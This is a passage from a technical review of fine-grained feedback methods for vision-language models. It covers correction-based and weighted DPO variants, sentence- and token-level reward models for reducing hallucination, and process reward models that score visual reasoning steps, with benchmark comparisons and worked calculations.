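This comparison changes the data as well as the granularity of the feedback, because the two datasets have different prompts and responses. The corrected responses were Muffin's own, so the corrections addressed mistakes made by the model being trained, while the rankings came from a project built around LLaVA. The source of the responses may matter a good deal. When the team trained LLaVA on the Muffin corrections, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with about 15% for Muffin after the VQAv2 step.

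The preferred responses also differ, because annotators rewrote the RLHF-V responses to be accurate, whereas the winner of a ranking may still contain errors. A corrected response holds more information than a ranked pair. At an average of 2.65 corrections each, 200 responses contain about 530 corrections, each with a location and a replacement. The result is good evidence that a human correction is worth more than a human ranking. Isolating the value of the location would require the same annotators to rank and correct the same responses.

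### Why ordinary DPO did almost as well

Yu and colleagues ran one test that kept the data fixed, training on the same corrected pairs with ordinary DPO instead of dense DPO. On 146 prompts, the model trained with ordinary DPO hallucinated in 84 responses (57.5%), compared with 81 (55.5%) for dense DPO. The rate of object errors was identical. Dense DPO had fewer position errors (7.5% against 11.6%) but more number errors (14.4% against 11.6%). Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

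A later comparison is no clearer. *CAT-PO* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 on a larger version of the RLHF-V dataset, with 5,733 pairs. On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, the hallucination rate was 26.3% with the RLHF-V method and 27.3% with ordinary DPO. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, the RLHF-V method did worse, at 60.4% against 58.3%.

The structure of the pairs probably explains much of this. In a minimal-edit pair, the two responses differ only in the corrected spans, so any text before the first edit cancels in the DPO margin, as any shared opening does. Most of the unchanged text after the edit should nearly cancel as well. For example, "For five guests you need" is about as likely after "a grey cat sits under it" as after "a black cat sits under it".

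The rise from 12.5% to 42% describes one response's score, but the loss depends on the margin, which is the difference between the two responses' scores. If the first of the 8 corrected tokens is the twentieth of the 64, the first 19 tokens contribute nothing to the margin, and 37 unchanged tokens remain after the first edit. If the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 0.5 for each corrected token and by 0.02 for each of those 37, the corrected tokens contribute 4.0 to the margin and the others 0.74. The corrected tokens therefore supply 84% of the margin in ordinary DPO, and a weight of five raises that to 96%.

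Ordinary DPO on minimal-edit pairs is therefore partly localised, even though each pair has a single label. Two descriptions that a model wrote separately would usually diverge within a few words, and little would cancel after that. So the RLHF-V ablation mostly tests whether extra weight on the corrections helps when the pairs already localise them. The FIRE-MPO results fit this account, since its edited pairs helped even ordinary DPO.

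The cancellation has limits. An edit can change whether later, unchanged words are correct. If a correction changes "four mugs" to "three mugs", a later "you need two more" goes from wrong to right. Cancellation also doesn't remove patterns within the edits. The text-only model that Li and colleagues trained on RLHF-V could usually identify the corrected version without the image, so the new wording often reveals which version was corrected.

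### Scoring each sentence

Marking a sentence as wrong takes less work than rewriting it, but it doesn't produce a better response to train on. A common solution is to train a reward model on the marks and use it to score new responses.

In *ViGoR* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024), 15 professional annotators judged 15,440 image captions sentence by sentence. If a sentence had an error, they chose its type from a list that included invented objects, wrong attributes and unreasonable guesses. The team then trained a reward model to judge the last sentence of a passage, given the image and the sentences before it.

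To improve LLaVA, the team had it write five descriptions for each of about 25,600 images. They scored each description by adding the penalties from the reward model and an object detector, which searched the image for every noun in the description. For each image, they kept the description with the lowest total penalty, deleted any sentence that mentioned an object the system judged absent, and fine-tuned LLaVA on what remained. The fine-tuning gives every token the same weight. The sentence labels help earlier, by making the selection of training text more accurate.

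For comparison, Yan and colleagues trained a reward model with one label per description. On MME, a benchmark of short questions about images, LLaVA scored 960.1 without a reward model, 1,027.4 with the response-level one and 1,309.3 with the sentence-level one. The response-level model was a weak baseline, because it labelled a description as bad if even one sentence contained an error. If each description has six sentences and each sentence has a 70% chance of being correct, only 12% of descriptions are flawless. All five candidates would then contain an error in about half of cases, and even a model that applied this rule perfectly couldn't choose between them. Counting the wrong sentences would also give each response a single score, and that score would usually separate them.

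The paper also gives the score of 1,309.3 for its complete system, which includes the object detector and the deletion of sentences. If the response-level run lacked those parts, they account for some of the gap. They were useful. When GPT-4V ranked descriptions from four versions of the model from 1 (best) to 4, the average rank was 2.24 for the version trained with only the detector, 2.55 for the one trained with only the human-based reward model, and 1.97 for the one trained with both.

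### A separate score for each type of error

*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) used AI models instead of annotators and classified errors by type as well as location. Jing and Du split each response into sub-sentences and had ChatGPT break these into atomic facts about objects, attributes and relationships. LLaVA-1.5 then checked each fact against the image. A sub-sentence was labelled an object hallucination if any of its object facts was false, and likewise for attributes and relationships. They then trained three reward models to predict the three labels.

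The final stage uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. At the end of each sub-sentence, the model receives a penalty that combines the three reward models' scores. In the kitchen answer, "Three mugs and a vase stand on the table" should get an object penalty, and "A black cat sits under it" should get an attribute penalty. "This is a kitchen" should get none.

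Jing and Du compared this with a single response-level reward model that also learned from AI labels. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 67% without reinforcement learning, 60% with the response-level reward and 36% with the three localised rewards. The difference between the response-level and localised results is about 23 of the 96 responses, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was much smaller on CHAIR, which counts invented objects in captions. The rate was 6.2% with the localised rewards and 7.0% with the response-level reward, which did no better than the model without reinforcement learning.

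These experiments don't separate the effect of locating errors from the effect of distinguishing their types, because they don't include a single reward model that scores sub-sentences for every kind of error. One result suggests that locating errors isn't enough by itself. Without the object reward model, the system still scored each sub-sentence for attributes and relationships, but its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 36% to 56%, nearly as high as with the response-level reward.

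### Corrections and severity scores from AI

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) automated all the work that annotators did in RLHF-V. GPT-4 and GPT-4V first labelled a small set of responses sentence by sentence, giving each hallucination's type, a reason and a severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (major). An open model trained on these labels then found the errors in new responses, and LLaVA rewrote those responses to remove the errors. The rewritten version became the preferred response.

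The table shows what each part contributed when the team trained LLaVA-1.5. Object HalBench and AMBER test image descriptions, and coverage is the share of the image's objects that the model mentions.

| Training | Responses with a hallucination, Object HalBench | Responses with a hallucination, AMBER | Coverage, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Rewriting without locating the errors first | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
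| Response-level feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Errors located and rewritten, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| The same pairs with severity weights | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

Locating the errors made the data much more useful for training. When LLaVA rewrote responses without any indication of which sentences were wrong, training on the results barely helped. Training on pairs built from located errors also worked much better than training on response-level feedback, even with ordinary DPO as the loss.

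Part of that second advantage probably came from describing less, since coverage fell from 53.6% with response-level feedback to 47.8% with located errors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the share of mentioned objects that didn't exist also fell on Object HalBench, from 8.9% to 3.6%.

The severity weights added little. Going from 6.7% to 5.3% would be a difference of four responses on a test of 300 images. The method also gives up the location that the detector found. It averages the severity $h_j$ of the $T$ sentences in the rejected response and applies the average to that whole response:

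$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - S \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\Big]\Big), \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

A five-sentence response with one major hallucination has an $S$ of 0.6, and so does one with three minor hallucinations.

The weight also stops a shared opening from cancelling out. With an $S$ of 0.6, the opening's words keep a coefficient of $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and become more likely. This is probably harmless, since the text before the first correction should be accurate, and it may help stop good responses from losing probability during DPO. But the small gain in the last row may therefore have little to do with severity.

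### Combining several levels

*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu et al., 2025) keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds three terms. One of these, the segment term, is close to RLHF-V's weighted loss. A program finds the changed segments by looking for sequences of at least three tokens that appear in the rejected response but not in the preferred one, so it marks a single wrong word together with its neighbours.

The token term compares the trained model's predictions with the reference model's at every position in each response and limits how far they diverge. It doesn't use labels on individual tokens. The image term trains the model to give the preferred response a higher probability with the original photograph than with a noisy copy.

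The team trained LLaVA-1.6, which has seven billion parameters, on RLHF-V pairs and removed the terms in different combinations.

| Terms in the loss | Responses with a hallucination, Object HalBench |
|---|---|
| DPO alone | 11.03% |
| DPO, segment and token | 9.19% |
| DPO and image | 9.76% |
| DPO, image and token | 8.55% |
| DPO, image and segment | 6.08% |
| All four | 4.92% |

Adding the two finer text terms to DPO lowered the rate by 1.8 points, and adding the image term lowered it by 1.3. Adding all three lowered it by 6.1 points, about twice the sum of the separate effects. One explanation is that a text loss can locate the wrong word without training the model to use the image to find the right one. The image term trains the model to use the image, and the segment term focuses that training on the words that matter. If so, the weak results for RLHF-V's weighted loss may be partly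 due to its lack of an image term.

The main comparison between CHiP and DPO, 4.9% against 11.0%, therefore overstates how much localisation contributes. CHiP's descriptions were also slightly less complete, with AMBER coverage of 57.8% compared with 61.0% for DPO.

### Weights that need no annotator

The weights can also come from a model's internal signals. In Cat-PO, Zheng and colleagues give each token a score $s_t$ for how closely it relates to the image. The score combines the token's total attention to the image, how concentrated that attention is on a few patches, and how similar the token's representation is to those patches. For the answer "A laptop and a cup are on the table", the similarity is 0.673 for "laptop" and 0.633 for "cup", but only 0.160 for "the".

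The method turns each score into a weight, which multiplies the token's log-ratio in the DPO loss:

$$w_t = \begin{cases} w_0 + T_t & \text{in the preferred response} \\ w_0 + (1 - T_t) & \text{in the rejected response} \end{cases} \qquad T_t = \tanh(s_t)$$

Here $w_0$ is a base weight. Training most strongly reinforces the words in the preferred response that are most closely tied to the image, and most strongly penalizes the words in the rejected response that are least tied to it.

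These scores measure relevance to the image as the model represents it, and a relevant word can still be wrong. If the model misidentifies a jug as a vase, "vase" may attract strong, focused attention and get only a light penalty. Conversely, a correct word like "the" can score low because it has little to do with any image. In a shared opening, a token's two weights no longer cancel, leaving a coefficient of about $2T_t - 1$. With scores equal to the similarities above, this coefficient is +0.17 for "laptop" and −0.68 for "the", so training would make a correct "the" less likely.

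Cat-PO's KL penalty, similar to FIRE-MPO's regulariser, should counteract such effects, and most of Cat-PO's improvement over DPO disappears without it. On AMBER, the hallucination rate was 27.3% with DPO, 23.7% with Cat-PO and 26.9% with Cat-PO without the penalty. On MMHal-Bench, the rates were 58.3%, 42.0% and 53.0%. The token weights alone made almost no difference on AMBER and a moderate one on MMHal-Bench. As with FIRE-MPO, the paper doesn't test ordinary DPO with the same kind of penalty, so it's unclear how much of the remaining gain depends on the weights.

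Finer weights can also lower scores. *ASPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) weights each sentence of the preferred response by how well it matches the image and how confident the model is in it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5 scored 63.12 with DPO, 65.16 with these sentence weights, and 59.56 with token weights. Matching a whole sentence to an image is probably more meaningful than matching the word "of". However, a version with one weight per response scored 54.90, though it should behave much like DPO. The weight calculation may have suited sentences best, in which case these results are weak evidence about granularity in general.

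### Splitting the score by quality instead of place

"Fine-grained" can also describe a reward model that judges several qualities of a response without locating errors. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-MDR, which has 21 dimensions, including object counting, object location and common-sense reasoning. For each question, the model picks the three most relevant dimensions, scores the whole response on each, and combines the scores into a weighted average. It could score the kitchen answer high on counting and low on object attributes, but it wouldn't identify "black" as the mistake.

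Judging responses on separate dimensions recovers information that a single preference hides. In the data for VL-MDR, AI judges compared about 414,000 pairs of responses, each on three dimensions. In 36% of the pairs, the response that was better overall failed to win on at least one dimension.

The breakdown also makes the reward model more accurate. After training on the same 200,000 pairs, a model with a single score matched the reference preferences on 64.55% of a benchmark's comparisons, while VL-MDR matched them on 70.81%. A version with 21 separate scores trained only on overall preferences reached 68.72%, so much of the gain didn't depend on the detailed labels.

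Chen and colleagues then used VL-MDR to choose the preferred responses for DPO training of a seven-billion-parameter model. The trained model performed almost the same as one trained on pairs chosen by Skywork-VL, a reward model that gives a single score. The two models tied on two of four benchmarks, and the one trained with VL-MDR led by 0.1 and 0.3 points on the others. DPO uses only which response won, so the model was not trained on the 21 scores themselves.

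## How are the steps of visual reasoning scored, and does it help?

An annotator can replace a false phrase in a description without changing the rest. A solution to a geometry problem is harder to repair, because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. Developers who want finer feedback on reasoning therefore often score the individual steps with a process reward model.

Step scores can improve a model's answers without further training of that model. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the process reward model scores their steps, and the user receives the solution with the highest overall score. This method, called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of solutions, requires one score per solution, so the developer has to combine each solution's step scores before choosing.

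### What text-only mathematics showed

Step scoring for images builds on work with text. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a GPT-4 model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained one reward model on about 800,000 of these labels and another on whether each solution's final answer was correct. Each reward model chose among 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer.

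However, the two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. In place of the annotators, the large step scorer labelled each solution twice, once by marking the steps up to the first mistake and once by judging whether the whole solution was right. A program produced a third set of labels by checking final answers. Reward models trained on the step labels were the best at selecting solutions at every dataset size. Those trained on the scorer's whole-solution labels came next, clearly ahead of those trained on final-answer checks.

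The choice of baseline matters because a final-answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Step labels catch these solutions and also locate mistakes, so their advantage over the check doesn't show that location is useful. The large scorer's single labels catch these solutions too. For a flawless solution they carry the same information as step labels, and for a flawed one they lack only the position of the first mistake. The lead of step labels over single labels is therefore good evidence that location itself helps, at least in hard text-only problems. Lightman and colleagues note that earlier work on grade-school mathematics found little difference between step and outcome supervision.

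### How VisualPRM labels a step

Human step labels are expensive. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, replaced the annotators with repeated sampling:

1. An InternVL2.5 model writes four solutions to each question about an image, and a program divides each solution into at most 12 steps.
2. For every step, the model receives the solution up to and including that step and finishes it 16 times.
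3. A program checks the 16 final answers. The share that are correct is the Monte Carlo step label.
4. A model with eight billion parameters learns to predict from the image, the question and the steps so far whether the latest step is right.
5. To choose among new solutions, this model gives each step a probability of being right, and the solution with the highest average wins.

The label for step $i$ is

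$$mc_i = \frac{\text{continuations from step } i \text{ that reach the correct answer}}{\text{continuations sampled from step } i}$$

Suppose a model reads an angle as 60° in one step, and 12 of the 16 continuations from there reach the correct answer. That step's label is 12/16 = 0.75. If the next step makes a bad deduction and only two of its 16 continuations reach the correct answer, its label is 0.125. VisualPRM then converts the labels to right or wrong, counting a step as wrong only if all 16 continuations fail. Both of these steps would therefore count as right.

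This rule is lenient because it tests whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is true. On a question with four options, random guessing would succeed at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. But when the team tightened the rule to require a label above 0.25, the accuracy of the selected solutions fell from 41.1% to 40.0%.

Wang and colleagues also tried labelling a step by whether it raised or lowered the share of successful continuations. This resembles the advantage, which Jia and colleagues recommend as a reward on theoretical grounds, but selection accuracy dropped to 37.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy labels, which is plausible with 16 continuations per step. If the true success rate is 0.5, the standard error is 0.125 for each share and about 0.18 for the difference between two shares, so a step that changes the chance of success by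 0.1 would be hard to detect. More continuations would reduce the noise, but the dataset has about two million steps and already required about 32 million continuations.

### How much the step scores add to selection

Choosing among eight solutions, VisualPRM raised the average accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B on seven benchmarks from 32.8% to 41.2%. The gain was 5.9 points for the 78-billion-parameter version and 3.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A comparison with simpler ways of choosing shows that much of this gain comes from having several solutions to choose from.

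| Way of choosing among InternVL2.5-8B's solutions | 8 solutions | 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 38.8% | 40.9% |
| Reward model with one score per solution | 39.7% | 39.7% |
| VisualPRM, average of step scores | 41.2% | 44.0% |

Majority voting, which needs no reward model, accounts for 6.0 of the 8.4 points gained with eight solutions. The reward model that gives one score per solution is a more informative baseline because it was trained on nearly the same data, with the step labels converted into one label per solution. Step scoring beat it by 1.5 points with eight solutions and 4.3 with 128. For another model, MiniCPM-V2.6, step scoring led by 1.7 and 2.2 points, respectively.

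The gap may be wider at 128 solutions because of a general weakness of reward models. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well, so a less reliable reward model stops benefiting from extra solutions sooner.

VisualPRM also helps when there is no image. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, from 75.5% to 81.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. It must therefore have learned something about mathematical reasoning in general, so the gains on visual benchmarks don't show how well it detects a misread diagram.

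### Separating perception steps from reasoning steps

Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, built the VL-PRM300K dataset to address this gap. GPT-4.1 wrote five solutions to each question in a fixed format, first describing the image in perception steps and then solving the problem in reasoning steps. The team sampled 16 continuations from every step, as was done for VisualPRM, but also had OpenAI's o4-mini judge the steps in order and stop at the first error.

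The final labels depended more on the judge, o4-mini, than on the sampled continuations. If o4-mini found an error, the solution stayed in the dataset without the steps after the error. If it found none, the solution stayed only when the sampled continuations agreed. This second rule removed about 13,000 solutions and left 290,000. Scorers trained on these labels selected better solutions than scorers trained on sampling alone. The two labelling methods agreed on only about 20% of incorrect samples.

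Perception errors made up 86% of the labelled errors. Most of the labelled errors (88%) come from RAVEN, a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver must find the missing tile in a three-by-three grid. RAVEN supplies 199,000 of the 290,000 solutions, and only 1,477 of its solutions were free of errors. The share of perception errors is similar, about 83%, across the other five sources, which include charts, science diagrams and photographs. It ranges from 59% for questions about everyday photographs to 96% for CLEVR-Math, a set of simple arithmetic problems about rendered scenes.

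The format of the solutions probably matters more. The perception steps always come first and the labels stop at the first error, so if a solution contains both kinds of error, as every failure that Lin and colleagues annotated did, only the misreading is counted. The 86% is therefore the share of misreadings among first errors in solutions that describe the image before reasoning about it. Their share of all errors could be much lower.

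The team trained two scorers, one with three billion parameters and one with seven billion. The table shows accuracy before and after selection with the larger one. MMMU tests university subjects, PuzzleVQA contains abstract puzzles, AlgoPuzzleVQA contains algorithmic puzzles, and the last two benchmarks test mathematics.

| Model that writes the solutions | MMMU | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA | MathVista | MathVision |
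|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 → 57.4 | 48.0 → 54.8 | 29.1 → 35.3 | 67.8 → 71.0 | 24.2 → 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 66.0 → 67.6 | 46.2 → 66.8 | 26.9 → 44.2 | 76.9 → 78.3 | 36.7 → 40.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 57.6 → 60.2 | 45.0 → 59.0 | 29.1 → 41.1 | 58.9 → 63.3 | 28.1 → 33.9 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.9 → 64.5 | 50.8 → 67.6 | 29.9 → 41.1 | 61.6 → 65.2 | 32.4 → 40.9 |

The gains are largest on the puzzles, which most resemble the RAVEN training data. Ong and colleagues suggest that the scorer brings out abilities that larger models don't show in a single answer. Majority voting does this too, and on PuzzleVQA the most common answer among Gemma3-27B's solutions was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the answer selected with the scorer.

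To test the value of perception labels, the team retrained the scorers without the samples that contained perception errors. With the seven-billion-parameter scorer, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 3.1 for Gemma3-12B, but by less than one point for the two larger models. Removing those samples also removed most of the error examples of any kind, leaving roughly 31,000 of 224,000, so part of the drop may be due to the scorers having fewer errors to learn from.

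Clearer evidence comes from a direct test in which GPT-4.1 changed one detail in each of 1,000 correct puzzle descriptions, and the scorers had to tell the altered descriptions from the originals. The larger scorer reached an F1 score of 70.3, averaged over correct and incorrect descriptions. When trained without examples of perception errors, it scored 33.3, the same score as accepting every description. Labels on reasoning errors alone evidently didn't teach it to check a solution's description of the image.

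### When one score for the whole solution works better

Ong and colleagues used the same scorer to pick the best next step each time the model continued a solution, to score every step of finished solutions and average the scores, or to give each finished solution a single score. The table gives average accuracy on MMMU, MathVista and the two puzzle benchmarks.

| Way of choosing | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B | Gemma3-27B |
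|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, no selection | 50.2% | 47.7% | 51.3% |
| Best next step each time | 51.7% | 52.1% | 58.9% |
| Average of step scores | 51.0% | 52.7% | 57.5% |
| One score for the whole solution | 54.6% | 55.9% | 59.6% |
| Majority voting | 53.5% | 53.2% | 59.7% |

The scorer was trained to score individual steps, but its selections were best when it scored whole solutions. Choosing one step at a time can fail because a plausible step can commit the model to a bad approach before the problem becomes visible. It is harder to explain why averaging did poorly.

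Averaging can hide a serious error. Suppose a scorer gives four steps of one solution 0.95 and the fifth 0.10, and gives all five steps of another solution 0.75. The averages are 0.78 and 0.75, so averaging favors the solution with a nearly certain mistake. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, gives 0.08 and 0.24 and reverses the choice. Ong and colleagues didn't report results for multiplication. But VisualPRM selected slightly better with the average step score (41.1%) than with the lowest one (40.4%), so hidden errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

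The training data may also contribute. VL-PRM300K leaves out every step after the first error, so the scorer was not trained to judge those steps, yet they count towards the average. VisualPRM's training data include them, and when Ong and colleagues tested VisualPRM with both scoring methods, the results differed by at most about 1.5 points and neither method was better for every model. But VisualPRM lost only half a point when its developers stopped the labels at the first error. In whole-solution scoring, the scorer may simply benefit from reading the entire argument and its answer before judging any of it.

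This result weakens the case for scoring steps separately during selection, but it is less informative about the value of training on step labels. The scorer was trained on step labels in every row of the table, and the study didn't train one on a single label per solution for comparison. Lightman and colleagues and the VisualPRM study did make that comparison, and step labels worked better in both. Labels that locate errors may therefore help a scorer learn to recognise them, even if it later returns only one score per solution.

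Selecting the best solution is also a poor test of how useful locating errors is for other tasks. A user can pick the best of eight solutions without knowing which step of another one is wrong, but needs to know that to repair it.

Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VILBENCH*, compared step and whole-response scoring without training the scorers. They prompted seven models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, to rate each step of GPT-4o's solutions from 1 to 5. Step scoring averaged all the ratings, while whole-response scoring used only the last step's rating. Whole-response scoring led on four of five benchmarks, by an average of just 0.3 points. Step scoring led by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes. On the two benchmarks where the team tried intermediate options, averaging the last two ratings beat using only the last one by 0.4 and 0.6 points.

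The kind of question affected accuracy more than the kind of score did. The MathVerse benchmark includes some problems that give most of the information in the text and others that put it in the diagram. Selection raised accuracy from 58.9% to about 62% on the text-heavy problems, but lowered it from 51.0% to about 49% on the diagram-heavy ones, whether the models scored steps or whole responses. Scoring each step doesn't help if the scorer can't check the steps against the diagram.

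ViLBench is a set of 600 questions that Tu and colleagues chose because step scoring had done better on them than whole-response scoring, so part of any advantage for step scoring on this set comes from how the questions were chosen. The advantage was 3.0 points for solutions by GPT-4o, the model whose solutions the team had used to choose the questions, and between zero and 0.9 points for solutions by three other models. These results date from early 2025 and are for general-purpose models acting as judges, so they don't rule out larger gains from newer models or from trained step scorers.

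### Checking a step's visual premises

In *Grounding the Score*, Wang and colleagues add a separate check, explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), to guard against scorers that misread the image.

The model writing the solution must state, for each step, the visual fact that the step relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or declare that it relies on none. Independently, another model looks at the image and lists measurements, relations and the structure of the figure. It does this once per question, so the list serves every step of every candidate solution. A matching program then gives each of the $M$ stated facts a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1, and combines the scores into a reliability $r$ for the whole solution:

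$$r = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(\epsilon + p_j)\Big), \qquad \alpha(r) = \sigma\big(10\,(r - 0.5)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is one millionth. A step judge scores each step from −1 to 1. EVPV multiplies the scores of steps that rely on the image by $\alpha(r)$ and leaves the other scores unchanged.

Suppose a solution states four visual facts, each with a support of 0.9. Then $r$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is about 0.98, and a step score of 0.8 barely changes. If one of the four facts has no support, $r$ drops to 0.03 and $\alpha$ to 0.009, so the same score becomes 0.007, which is practically neutral.

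The check identifies the unsupported fact, but the scoring doesn't use its location, so one bad fact moves the scores of all the steps that use the image toward zero. Wang and colleagues name this as a limitation. The multiplier also shrinks justified penalties. If the judge correctly gave a misreading −0.8, the score would rise to about −0.007. The matching is loose too. It treats numbers within 15% of each other as equal, so a solution that reads a 70° angle as 80° would pass.

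The lists of facts contain mistakes too. Human annotators checked the lists for 534 questions and found that the image supported 82% of the facts. The lists covered 92% of the facts needed for a solution. Models were fairly reliable at declaring when a step used the image, with an omission rate of 5.9%.

When used to select among eight solutions by InternVL2.5-8B, EVPV averaged 46.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for VisualPRM. For the 38-billion-parameter version, the averages were 58.3% and 54.1%. But with the smaller model, EVPV did worse than VisualPRM (29.5% against 35.8%) on the version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image, where a visual check should be most useful.

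The multiplier probably contributes little of the gain. It is always positive, so it can't change the sign of a step's score. A ranking that counts only the steps with positive scores is therefore unaffected by it, and was only 0.6 to 1.2 points less accurate on each of five benchmarks. The list of facts seems more useful as evidence for the step judge. On VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions with human labels on the steps, removing the list lowered the F1 score from 67.5 to 62.1. The multiplier could not have caused that drop, because F1 depends only on whether the judge calls each step right or wrong.

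### Reasoning before scoring

VisualPRM scores each step without first writing anything about the problem. In *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the scorer first writes a short analysis of the image and the complete solution, then gives each step a 0 or a 1. It writes the analysis once and reuses it for every step.

Training uses only the clearer of VisualPRM's Monte Carlo labels. A label of at least 0.75 counts as right and one of at most 0.125 as wrong, so both steps in the earlier example, with 12 and two successful continuations out of 16, just qualify. The scorer first learns from about 5,600 step labels accompanied by analyses from a larger model, Kimi-K2.6. It is then trained with reinforcement learning on 40,000 more solutions, with a reward based mainly on how well its verdicts match the labels.

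Writing the analysis improved the final scorer's F1 score on VisualProcessBench from 65.5 to 69.2. It also increased the time per solution from about 0.55 to 2.1 seconds, which adds up when a developer scores many candidates for every question.

The gains in selection were far larger than VisualPRM's in the same test, which used eight solutions per question and six benchmarks.

| Model that writes the solutions | No selection | VisualPRM | VRPRM |
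|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.9% | 43.0% | 58.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 40.6% | 47.0% | 64.0% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.9% | 52.7% | 72.0% |

The paper doesn't report selection results without the written analysis, so it's unclear how much the analysis helps. The two scorers also start from different models. VRPRM builds on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer model already trained to reason at length. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with VisualPRM doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer labels.

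A scorer that can solve a problem can choose well between solutions without locating any error, by favouring those that reach its own answer. This could explain a good part of the gains, especially on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, where accuracy with InternVL2.5-8B's solutions rose from 35.1% to 72.9%. Measuring what the step verdicts add would require having the same model analyse each solution and give it a single score instead of judging each step.

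## What happens when located errors guide reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can directly use the location of an error, because GRPO's update is a sum over tokens and each token could have its own advantage. Min and colleagues built Perceval, a process reward model, for this purpose.

### From false phrases to token advantages

Perceval takes the image, the question and a response as input. It writes an analysis of each claim about the image, then either labels the response correct or lists the exact phrases that contradict the image. For the kitchen answer, it should list phrases like "a vase" and "A black cat". It checks only perception, so it should not list the faulty subtraction.

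The training questions came mostly from visual search, where the answer depends on a small object in a large picture. An ordinary model answered them, a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the hallucinations in its answers, and Perceval learned to reproduce the marks.

During reinforcement learning, a program looks for each listed phrase in the response and builds a token mask, with $m_{i,t}=1$ for the tokens in those phrases and 0 for the rest. The advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ becomes

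$$\hat A'_{i,t} = \hat A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\,|\hat A_i|$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a flagged token's advantage is 0.9 instead of 1 in a successful response, and −1.1 instead of −1 in a failed one. All other tokens keep their original advantage.

If the model describes a nonexistent vase but still gives the right answer, training reinforces "a vase" nine tenths as strongly as the true statements around it. Any value of $\alpha$ below 1 would still reinforce the phrase, and $\alpha = 1$ would only make the update ignore it.

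Over many responses, the mask does lower the average advantage of a hallucinated phrase. Suppose half the responses in each group succeed, and the phrase appears equally often in successes and failures. Its advantages average zero under plain GRPO and −0.1 with the mask. But if more than 55% of the responses containing the phrase succeed, the average is positive even with the mask.

The penalty also has no effect when every response in a group succeeds or every one fails, because the advantage it scales is then zero. If all four responses in a group are correct but mention the same non-existent vase, the model gets no training signal about the vase, even if Perceval flagged it in each response.

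A fixed penalty would avoid both problems. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* subtracts up to 0.5 from the advantage of a suspicious token, whatever the size of that advantage. If seven of eight responses succeed, each success has an advantage of about 0.38, so the penalty can lower a token's advantage to −0.12 and discourage that token. However, the method selects tokens by how uncertain the model is and how much they depend on the image, and a token can be unusual in these respects without being false. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses dependence on the image to redistribute a response's advantage among its tokens while preserving the total. This doesn't locate errors either, because a misreading can depend on the image as much as a correct reading.

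### Results against plain GRPO

Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with three and seven billion parameters, with and without the mask.

| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects in large images) | 80.10 | 83.25 | 84.29 | 86.39 |
| BLINK (basic visual skills) | 49.13 | 48.75 | 53.55 | 54.49 |
| MMStar (questions that need the image) | 55.3 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
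| MME-RealWorld-Lite (practical scenes) | 46.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision (competition mathematics) | 23.36 | 26.32 | 27.96 | 30.92 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 65.1 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.32 | 86.48 | 85.16 | 84.44 |

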